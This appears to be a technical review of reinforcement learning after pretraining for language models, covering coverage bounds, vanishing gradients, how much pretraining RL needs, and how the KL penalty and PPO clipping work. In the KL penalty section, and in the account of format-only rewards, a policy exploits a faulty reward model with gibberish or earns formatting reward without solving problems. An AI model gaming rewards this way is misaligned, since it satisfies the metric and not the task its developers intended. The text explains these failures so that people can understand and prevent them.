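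Coverage is thus necessary for efficient computation, but not for learning from few rewards. XPO, an earlier algorithm, gives the model a bonus for exploring, and the number of rewards it needs doesn't depend on coverage. But nobody knows how to compute its updates efficiently, even for simple models.

Foster and colleagues propose an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that achieves both kinds of efficiency when coverage is good. It draws many responses from the starting model but requests rewards only for those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already scored. The number of rewards stays small however many responses it draws, and the number of responses grows polynomially with $C_{\text{cov}}$. This filtering at sampling time seems essential. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can match SpannerSampling by changing only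 the training objective and sampling from the resulting policies.

The problem can be much easier when handled one token at a time. Suppose the target policy always chooses the right token in a 20-token answer, and the starting model chooses each one half the time. The ratio of the target policy's probability to the starting model's is 2 for each token but $2^{20}$, about a million, for the whole answer. If an algorithm could learn each token before moving to the next, it would need only a few attempts per token.

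Foster and colleagues prove that token-level coverage can replace sequence-level coverage under two conditions. First, the algorithm must be able to return to any partial answer it has visited and continue from there. Second, the target policy must be a next-token model of the same simplified type as the one in training, with the same fixed features. The second condition is restrictive because a target that is simple as a distribution over whole answers may have no such token-by-token form. They present the result as a proof of concept.

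More informative rewards can also reduce the number of scored responses needed for training. For prompts on which the base model does hardly better than chance, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that training with a reward for the final answer can require a number of scored responses that is exponential in the length of the answer. With a process reward, which checks the response so far after each token, the number grows only linearly with length. In their simulations, responses that started with a probability near zero remained that unlikely under the final-answer reward but became more likely under the process reward. ScratchGAN's discriminator similarly helped train a randomly initialized network by scoring text word by word.

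### Why next-token training improves coverage

Pretraining aims to reduce cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence of the data from the model plus a constant, so lowering one lowers the other. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this objective improves coverage as a side effect, even though cross-entropy can be a poor guide to what RL will achieve.

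They measure coverage with a profile that depends on the number of attempts $N$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. The profile is the share of the data's answers that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under $\pi$, so lower is again better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N sampling to do well with about $N$ samples.

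A model with lower cross-entropy can be worse at finding answers by sampling. Suppose a hypothetical model A makes every answer in the data about seven times too rare, which gives a KL divergence of 2 nats. Model B gives 90% of answers the right probability but makes the other 10% about three million times too rare. Its divergence is $0.1 \times 15 = 1.5$ nats, so its cross-entropy is lower. But with 100 attempts, model A can find every kind of answer, while model B has practically no chance of finding a tenth of them.

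The KL divergence adds up over tokens, so it tends to grow with the length of the text. Chen and colleagues use it to derive a simple rule that Best-of-N needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples to reduce the failure rate to $\varepsilon$. For a divergence of 5 nats and a failure rate of 10%, that is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile stayed about the same and Best-of-N still worked. In another run, the divergence kept falling while coverage got worse.

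Next-token training nevertheless tends to produce good coverage because of the logarithm in its loss. Suppose a model makes 100 of 1,000 training texts at least 100 times too rare. It then loses at least $100 \times \ln 100$, or about 460 nats, on those texts, compared with a model that knows the true distribution. To fit the training data best, it would have to regain all of that by giving the other texts more than their true probability. There is a limit to how much any model can gain that way, since its probabilities must add up to 1. A best-fitting model therefore can't have very many such gaps. Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound of the form

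$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\log N} + C_{\text{coarse}}$$

Both terms shrink as the amount of training data grows, and neither depends explicitly on the length of the text. The first also shrinks as the number of attempts increases. The second accounts for answers so rare that none appeared in the training data. A model may give such an answer a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but coverage worsens only by the small share of answers that are this rare.

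The bound applies to the model that best fits the training data, from a class that includes the true distribution. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't always find this model. Chen and colleagues give an example in which coverage after a single pass through the data worsens with length, and show that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence. They also assume that the data contain good answers to the task. Pretraining on text without proofs probably would not give a model coverage of proofs.

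### When rewards barely differ

A group of samples with identical rewards produces no update, and more samples might seem to be the obvious remedy. But Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the exact gradient, averaged over every possible response, is also tiny when rewards hardly vary. For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x;\theta)$, they show that

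$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma \cdot \mathrm{STD}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response, STD is the standard deviation of its reward, and $\gamma$ now measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's outputs. The bound holds whether the average reward is high or low.

The simplest case is a prompt with one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is then just $p$, and RL follows the gradient

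$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$$

SFT on the same answer follows $\nabla_\theta \log p$, without the factor $p$ that appears in the average RL update. If $p$ is one in a million, the average RL update is a millionth the size of the SFT update. In a simplified model, Razin and colleagues prove that the time RL needs grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while the time SFT needs grows at most as fast as $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the RL bound by 100 and the SFT bound by 1.5.

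To separate this problem from bad luck in sampling, they used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded only one label. When the network had learned to give that label a low probability, RL couldn't reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even though the exact gradient accounted for every possible answer, whereas SFT reached one quickly.

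Razin and colleagues also looked for the problem in GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the seven contained many prompts for which the model's samples received low rewards that barely varied. In one of these, ToTTo, the task is to write a sentence describing a table. The pretrained model often continued the input instead of describing it, so nearly all its samples were about equally bad. RL did worse relative to SFT on datasets where such prompts were more common.

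A short round of SFT before RL helped, while higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for more varied output did not. On one question-answering dataset, 40% of the usual SFT steps on only 1% of the examples were enough for RL to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. So few examples probably taught the model little about the stories in the questions. More likely, they taught it to answer instead of continuing the text, after which some answers scored better than others.

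### A task small enough to follow

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) works out the whole process on a toy problem. The input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product, called the parity. For the input 1, −1, −1, 1, a short demonstration gives only the answer, 1, while a long one gives the running products 1, −1, 1, 1, ending in the answer. Each running product depends on just two numbers, so a network learns the long form easily. The number of examples needed to learn to give the parity in one step seems to grow exponentially with the length of the list.

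Let $p$ now stand for the share of long demonstrations in the training data. With lists of 50 numbers and $p = 0.25$, small transformers were still guessing after next-token training on about ten million sequences when decoded greedily, which means always taking the most probable token. When sampled, the same models wrote a long, correct response 25% of the time and a short guess 75% of the time. Half the guesses were right, so their accuracy was $0.25 + 0.75/2 = 62.5\%$, or $(1+p)/2$ in general.

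Greedy decoding fails because of the second token. Every long response begins with the first number in the list, and so does half of the short guesses, since the guess is equally likely to be 1 or −1. After that first token, the model has two options:

- It continues with the running products, which has an overall probability of $p$.
- It stops, which has an overall probability of $(1-p)/2$.

Continuing is the more probable option only if $p > (1-p)/2$, which means $p > 1/3$. Below that share, greedy decoding always stops after one token, and its answer is no more accurate than a coin flip. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in experiments with transformers.

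RL changes the shares. In the version they analyse, the model samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. All of the long responses survive this filter, but only half of the short ones do, so the new share of long responses is

$$p_{n+1} = \frac{p_n}{p_n + (1-p_n)/2} = \frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

The odds of a long response, $p_n/(1-p_n)$, double in each round, so a share that starts at 25% rises to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. Greedy accuracy jumps from chance to 100% when the share passes one third, which happens in the first round. A model that starts at 1% needs six rounds to pass one third. The number of rounds grows with $\log((1-p)/p)$, where $p$ is the starting share, so it stays small even when long demonstrations are very rare.

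Although few rounds are needed, the number of samples still grows with $1/p$. If one in a million responses is long, 19 rounds would be enough, but the first round has to sample millions of responses to get more than a few long ones. The theorem therefore allows the work in each round to grow polynomially with $1/p$, and it covers the whole procedure only if long demonstrations are not exponentially rare.

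Some of the experiments also failed in ways that fit this account. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to RL too early in pretraining, responses got longer but were not always correct. In a similar test on multiplying two seven-digit numbers, where 10% of the demonstrations were long, next-token training did not learn the long method in any of three runs, so RL had nothing to amplify. With five-digit numbers, next-token training did learn the method, and RL then raised greedy accuracy from near zero to a high level. Someone who looked only at greedy answers could easily mistake this for a new ability.

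### Did priors matter more than algorithms?

In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao divides RL into algorithms, environments and priors, and argues that researchers spent decades wrongly focused on algorithms. He writes that once a model has good priors from language pretraining and an environment in which it can reason before it acts, the "RL algorithm might be the most trivial part".

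The theory of coverage supports the first half of this argument. Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm in their framework, so a better RL algorithm can't fully make up for a starting model that almost never writes a good answer. The theory also helps explain something Yao finds puzzling. Letting a model reason adds an enormous number of useless actions, which Yao compares to adding infinitely many empty boxes to a game in which one box holds a million dollars. In the parity task, writing out 50 running products increases the number of possible responses from 2 to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. But the pretrained model puts a quarter of its probability on the single correct sequence, so the number of other sequences hardly matters.

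A prior from general text does not suit every task. Yao describes CALM, an agent he built on GPT-2 to play text-based games. It needed millions of RL steps to improve at one game and could not transfer what it had learned to another. He attributes this to how different such games are from ordinary internet text. The prior's usefulness depends on how well it covers the particular task, and a model can write fluent English without that coverage.

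The claim that the algorithm is trivial is harder to defend. Policies change during training, and a good answer that was common at the start can become rare. Suppose a policy chooses among three answers:

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 20% | 19.8% |
| Nearly as good | 0.95 | 70% | 71.4% |
| Bad | 0 | 10% | 8.8% |

The figures are for an exact REINFORCE update with a learning rate of 1. The average reward rises from 0.865 to 0.876, but the probability of the best answer falls. Each answer's logit changes by its probability times its advantage over the average reward, so the common answer's logit rises more than the best answer's. In this example, the best answer's probability recovers once the bad answer has become rare.

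Huang and colleagues construct a case in which REINFORCE takes exponentially long to recover the best answer's probability. The starting model gives that answer a probability of at least one in six, and the algorithm uses exact gradients, so the cause is neither poor initial coverage nor unlucky sampling. The reward rises throughout, but REINFORCE first makes the best answer's probability exponentially small, which leaves almost no gradient to raise it again. They call this coverage collapse. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward is also too weak to stop the collapse in time.

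Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem by always drawing from the starting model. For RL, Huang and colleagues recommend periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty can stay strong without permanently tying the policy to its starting point. For models with frozen features, they prove that the number of samples and updates needed by several algorithms with such resets depends on the original model's coverage. Their worst case shows that two algorithms with the same prior and rewards can need vastly different amounts of training, but it is artificial and doesn't show how often real training runs lose good answers this way.

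## How much pretraining is needed before reinforcement learning works?

Nobody has found a fixed amount of pretraining after which RL starts to work. In one experiment, a model with a billion parameters began to improve at school maths after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. In another, a fully pretrained model 14 times that size made no progress at repairing software. The starting model's existing success rate on the task seems to matter most, and that rate depends more on whether the training data resembled the task than on the model's size.

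### Changing the odds of one sentence

The film-quotation experiment of Clay and colleagues tests this most directly, because they changed the starting probability of a single sentence and kept the reward the same. The sentence was the *Forrest Gump* line about life and a box of chocolates. They used three versions of each of four models:

- The unmodified model.
- A raised version, which they fine-tuned on film quotations, with the target making up 20% of the examples.
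- A suppressed version, which they trained in the opposite direction, so that its next-token loss on the target went up.

During RL, an output that contained the quotation received a reward between 0.5 and 1, lower if it had extra words, and any other output received 0. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after RL. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

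| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

The starting probability predicts the result much better than model size does. The largest model made no progress from a starting probability of zero, while the smallest reached 92.5% once fine-tuning had raised its starting probability to 8%. Every run that began at 3.5% or more ended above 92%.

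It is harder to say how sudden the change is, because no run began between 0.5% and 3.5%. The unmodified Qwen2-7B also spent about 40 training steps on a plateau before improving, so a shorter run would have counted as a failure. The result for the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B is unclear because Clay and colleagues describe the run as a complete failure with a flat reward curve, but their own results show it finishing at 10%. If the 10% is right, the model finished above the level from which Qwen2-7B rose to 99.9%, and it might have improved with more training.

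A model with no successes in 10,000 samples may still have a success rate of one in 100,000, though a rate above about 0.03% is unlikely. The suppressed models are also an extreme case, because training a model against a sentence may make it less likely to produce that sentence than a model that has never seen it.

### What partial credit adds

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer text. For the target "good morning", the output "good evening" would earn 0.75, because three of its 12 characters have to be replaced.

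With the partial-credit reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, compared with 0.7%. Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. Partial credit therefore helped when the quotation was rare, but not when it never appeared. However, the raised version of Qwen3-1.7B produced fewer exact matches than it did with the sparse reward, probably because a close copy already received nearly the full reward.

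The second task was a problem from the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factorises as $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

For the dense reward, a second language model checked each response for five steps of the solution, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the duplicate. The steps were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. An answer of 118, a near miss, earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 128 attempts.

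| Training | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| RL, reward for the answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| RL, reward for steps and answer | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour with "vanishing support" in the starting model. The improvement from 3.9% to 92.2% is impressive, but the model had solved the problem in five of 128 attempts before any RL, so the behaviour was not absent from the starting model. The step rewards also used information from a known solution, including the exact mistake that leads to 118, so only someone who had already solved the problem could have written them.

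The suppressed model started from zero and never gave the right answer, even with the step rewards. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned parts of the solution. The answer 118 also earns a reward of 0.6, and the model may have settled on that answer.

In the results for the answer-only reward, a starting rate of 3.9% on the maths problem led to only 10.2%, while 3.5% on the quotation led to 99.9%. The two runs used different models, but the gap is so large that the starting rate is unlikely to be the only factor.

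### Stopping pretraining early

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of pretraining, whereas Clay and colleagues adjusted finished models. Bansal's team trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and ran GRPO on each. The model received a reward for a correct final answer to a maths problem and a small reward for using the right format.

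Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the accuracy of the copy pretrained on 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. That is a fifth of the roughly 20 billion tokens that a model of this size should be trained on under a common rule of thumb. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by RL when SFT used only one worked solution per problem. When SFT used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by RL gave the best first-attempt accuracy.

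The 18% comes from a successful run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, runs from the same copy of the model succeeded or failed depending only on the random seed. In one failed run, the reward on held-out problems reached just 10%, all of it for formatting, because the model had learned how to present an answer but not how to find one. The reward on the training problems was nearly the same as in a successful run, so it didn't reveal the failure. By 10 billion tokens, runs no longer failed this way.

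Two details make 4 billion tokens a poor general estimate. Bansal and colleagues measured the initial 2% with eight worked examples in the prompt, because the early copies could not reliably follow a question-and-answer format, but they measured the 18% without examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the format. Maths also made up about 20% of the training mix, which is unusually high. If that share stayed constant, the model had trained on some 800 million tokens of maths by the time RL first worked. A model trained on ordinary web text would probably need more than 4 billion tokens.

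Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied what further pretraining adds once RL can make progress. They used chess because the data are easy to control and the moves easy to check. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in human games, with each move written as four tokens. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and RL to reward them for solving puzzles with every move correct.

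For the range they studied, the share of puzzles that a model solves on its first attempt follows

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation spent on RL, $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen reference amount, and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. If $B$ were 0.05, for example, a hundred times as much RL would raise the score by 10 percentage points.

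More pretraining improved both parts of the formula. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL (rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99). The gain $B$, which reflects how fast a model learns from RL, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation of 0.84). Model size had a weaker positive effect.

For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of a fixed compute budget to spend on RL rather than pretraining rose from 5% when the budget was small to 32% when it was large. With a small budget, starting RL early gave worse results because the additional RL didn't make up for the weaker starting model.

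Shen and colleagues found no sudden jump, but their design made one less likely to appear. They first trained every model on puzzles with SFT, which may have removed the kind of failure Bansal and colleagues saw in their early copies. The main scores also exclude the hardest puzzles, which the models rarely solved. The formula therefore describes how RL results improve when the model can already earn the reward.

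The same pattern appeared across 14 copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model, trained mostly on maths text and saved between 10 and 200 billion tokens. That range begins where the seed failures of Bansal and colleagues ended, although the two training mixes were different. The close link with pretraining loss is a little surprising, since the theory of coverage shows that loss can be a misleading guide to RL. Loss may be a good guide here because the models within each experiment learned from the same kind of data.

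### More parameters or better data?

Bansal and colleagues compared the two directly on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. RL on the original model helped less here, and stayed behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. They then tried two changes:

1. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. It was better at MATH before RL, but RL added no more than it had for the smaller model.
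2. They kept the model at 1 billion parameters and added 10 billion tokens of maths and reasoning text. RL then added substantially more, and matched SFT on the benchmark.

The comparison favours the larger model in one respect, since quadrupling the parameters takes far more computation than adding a fifth more data. However, more than a billion of the added tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems. The result therefore supports adding data closely matched to the task, but doesn't show that 10 billion extra tokens of any kind would have helped. Two model sizes are also too few to show what happens in models hundreds of times larger.

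A small amount of relevant pretraining data can be enough for RL to work if the model can combine it with something it already knows. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with models of 100 million parameters and artificial word problems. The same calculation can appear in different stories, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining included problems with 2 to 20 arithmetic operations in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in another. RL then used both kinds of story equally, at every length.

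When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the longer calculations over to the new story. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The models evidently needed only enough simple examples to connect the new story to calculations they had already learned, not examples of the finished skill. The change happens between 0.1% and 1%, a tenfold range, so these results don't show how abrupt it is either.

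The difficulty of the RL problems also mattered. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with up to 10 operations. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models sometimes solved, improved their results on longer problems. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which they almost never solved, helped much less.

Developers now often add mid-training between general pretraining and RL, which is more next-token training on selected data. *PRISM* (2026) tested it on six model families. RL alone left most of them scoring near zero on AIME problems. Mid-training followed by RL raised the average over six benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42, with mid-training contributing 14 to 18 points and RL another 8 to 12. One family, Nemotron-H, made moderate progress on AIME without mid-training, perhaps because its pretraining had already covered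 more of what it needed.

### Tasks that look unlike ordinary text

A simple puzzle can still be unfamiliar to a language model. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse, and a language model usually receives the board as rows of symbols. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model predicted such boards. The model's perplexity was about 164, whereas guessing uniformly among the seven symbols a square can hold would give 7. The model did much better on ALFWorld, which describes household tasks in sentences, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

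The RL results split the same way. The model learned ALFWorld quickly, but its success rate on four-by-four Sudoku fell from 1.6% before RL to zero afterwards. Chen, Zhu and colleagues then added a description of the board in more ordinary language, and RL with the same model and puzzle reached 39.1%. It reached 59.6% when they also used SFT on the model's own games to teach it how each move changes the board. Much of the difficulty therefore came from how the puzzle was written. But for a 3-billion-parameter model playing Sokoban, adding the description lowered the result from 31.4% to 26.2%.

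Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar contrast in *RAGEN*. Their models improved at Sokoban and then collapsed, while the same RL methods succeeded on WebShop. They attribute the success on WebShop to a strong language prior and high initial rewards. However, they used a model six times larger for WebShop, so size may explain part of the difference.

In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran RL on several sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives success rates on four-by-four Sudoku and on a two-by-two Rubik's cube scrambled with three turns, before and after RL.

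| Parameters | Sudoku | Rubik's cube |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% → 0% | 3% → 11% |
| 1.5 billion | 0% → 18% | 4% → 11% |
| 3 billion | 0% → 6% | 4% → 14% |
| 7 billion | 8% → 74% | 10% → 11% |

On Sudoku, only the model that could already solve some puzzles learned to solve most of them. Below that level the results were erratic, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better than one twice its size. On the cube, neither a larger model nor a higher starting success rate made much difference.

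RL without pretraining works well enough when there are few actions to try. Wang, Ma and colleagues used RL to train networks of roughly 10,000 parameters on the same tasks, starting from random weights, and the best ones solved 85% of the Sudokus and 91% of the cubes. For the cube, training took about ten minutes on ordinary processors. These networks choose directly among a few legal moves, whereas a language model has to express each move in tokens from a vocabulary of more than 30,000.

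The language models could learn from the small networks' games. After SFT on these games, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 29% of the Sudokus, and RL raised this to 97%. On the cube, SFT alone brought it to 89%, and RL raised this to 90%. The model had enough capacity for both tasks but had rarely or never played well by itself.

The cube may also explain why RL led to such different results from similar starting rates. Starting from about 4%, RL raised the success rate to 99.9% on the quotation, 10.2% on the AIME problem and 14% on the cube. Every success at the quotation consists of the same words, so each one makes the next more likely. A lucky series of turns solves one scramble but may be useless for the next. If so, RL needs a reasonable chance of sampling a method that will work again, and a success rate can overstate that chance. In the parity task, half of the short guesses were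 correct even though they used no method.

Software repair combines long answers with very sparse rewards. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applied RL to a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source programs. The model could run commands and edit files, and received a reward only if the program's tests passed. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps, and the outputs shrank to about four tokens.

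Over five more runs, Verma adjusted the training a little at a time. The last run stayed stable for 146 steps, but the model still didn't learn to fix more bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. The weak starting model is one possible cause. Verma also blames the small number of tasks and the partial rewards for activity such as running commands and writing longer output. Clay and colleagues' step rewards were just as dense, but they were for progress towards the solution. This is one practitioner's account of one model, so it is weak evidence about how stronger models would do.

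Mid-training might also help RL on agentic tasks, but the evidence is limited. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares a model with and without it. The mid-trained model started about two points ahead on a human-checked version of SWE-bench and kept its lead through 20 steps of RL. Neither score changed much during RL, and there was only one run of each model, so the test doesn't show that mid-training increased how much RL could improve the model.

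### A sharp threshold or a rising chance?

A limited number of samples can make results look as if there were a threshold even when there isn't one. Suppose a run makes 100 updates and samples 128 answers to the same problem for each update, or 12,800 in all. The table gives the chance that at least one of these answers is correct, assuming the model's success rate doesn't change before the first success.

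| Starting probability | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |

The chance of at least one success rises steadily over a wide range of starting probabilities. But an experiment that tested only the first and last rows would find one model that almost never succeeded and one that nearly always succeeded at least once. With ten times as many samples per run, the same chances would occur at starting probabilities one-tenth as large. One success does not guarantee that the model will learn the task, as the format-only runs of Bansal and colleagues illustrate.

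The experiments fit a chance of success that rises with pretraining better than they fit a sharp threshold. Some seeds succeeded and others failed from the same early checkpoint, and among the smaller models, larger ones did not consistently do better at Sudoku. The results that look most like a threshold, such as those for the quotation, come from widely spaced starting points, which could hide a gradual rise. Still, a model that almost never succeeds at first will usually stay that way in any affordable run.

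How much pretraining it takes to get past that limit depends on the task and on how much of the data prepares the model for it. Model size seems to help mainly by making the first successes more common, as with the 7-billion-parameter model on Sudoku, but it didn't help Qwen3-8B with a sentence the model never produced. None of these experiments trained very large models, and developers usually give larger models more data, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate outside a controlled study.

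Taking more samples for each problem is not a reliable substitute. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on problems that it had solved at most eight times in 64 attempts, using either 5 or 64 samples per problem. Both settings reached similar accuracy, and using 5 samples generally took less computation. A precaution that takes less computation is to sample the starting model before RL begins. In their experiments, models that more often solved a problem at least once in several attempts generally did better after RL. It is also useful to read those successes as well as count them because, as with the cube, a model can have a 10% success rate and still gain almost nothing.

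## How does the KL penalty work, and what does it prevent?

Once a pretrained model has made reward reachable, the KL penalty is meant to keep RL from ruining the model's text. It works by changing the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a form that later work on human feedback widely adopted. A text $y$ written for a prompt $x$ earns

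$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the original reward, $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the frozen reference model (written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ above), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write the text, and negative when it is less likely, in which case the penalty becomes a bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

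### One training step

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure as pseudocode. Leaving out the details, one step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The policy and the reference model both process these responses and give the log-probability of every token.
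4. The trainer subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities from the policy's, multiplies the difference by $\beta$, and deducts the result from the score.
5. An RL algorithm updates the policy so that responses with a high penalised reward become more likely.

The deduction usually applies token by token. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gives a word a probability of 0.3. If the reference model gives it 0.1, the log-ratio is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ nats and the deduction is about 0.11 points of reward. If the reference model gives it 0.0001, the log-ratio is about 8 nats and the deduction is about 0.8 points. The policy therefore gets feedback on a strange word where it occurs, even though the score arrives only at the end.

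At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero for any text. It grows as the policy changes, but it doesn't forbid any text in advance.

### Why nonsense stops paying

Suppose $\beta$ is still 0.1 and a faulty reward model gives 8 points to one string of 24 random words. The reference model gives each word a probability of about one in 10,000, so the whole string has a log-probability of $24 \times \ln(0.0001) \approx -221$. After some training, the policy writes this string more than a third of the time. The table uses made-up figures to compare the string with two fluent continuations.

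| Continuation | Reward | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Penalty | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −50 | −48 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cheerful | 3 | −44 | −50 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Gibberish | 8 | −1 | −221 | 22 | −14 |

The gibberish has gone from the best text to by far the worst, so the next updates make it rarer. Its penalty shrinks as it gets rarer, but it scores above the cheerful continuation's 2.4 points only while its log-probability under the policy is below −165. That is a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-72}$, so low that the policy will never write it again.

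Real gibberish is about as improbable as this example assumes. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token sequences that would get the highest score from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the chatbot Llama 2, or roughly −10 nats for each of its 133 tokens. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama 2, would have a KL divergence from Llama 2 of about 13 nats but would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. With any $\beta$ above about 0.002, the KL penalty would exceed that gain.

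### PPO's limit on each update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for the last step, has its own limit on policy changes, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. PPO often makes several updates from one batch of texts, and these can go wrong if the policy has changed too much since it generated the batch. PPO therefore computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the batch was generated. If the token did better than expected, the objective stops pushing its probability up once this ratio exceeds $1 + \epsilon$. If the token did worse, the objective stops pushing its probability down once the ratio falls below $1 - \epsilon$.

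PPO limits each batch's change relative to the current policy, so small changes can still add up across batches. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token whose probability rose by 20% per batch would go from one in 10,000 to one in two within 47 batches. The style experiments by Ziegler and colleagues used about 2,000 batches. The KL penalty measures the distance from the original model, so it counts the total change, but it does little to stop a single update from being too large.

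According to *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the two limits increasingly conflict as training goes on, because the policy has to stay close both to where it started and to where it is now. The paper tests a KL penalty split between the original model and the current policy. A large language model chose the resulting answers over those from standard PPO in 58.5% of comparisons. The conflict seems to make the answers worse, though not by very much in this test.

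### From melodies to dialogue

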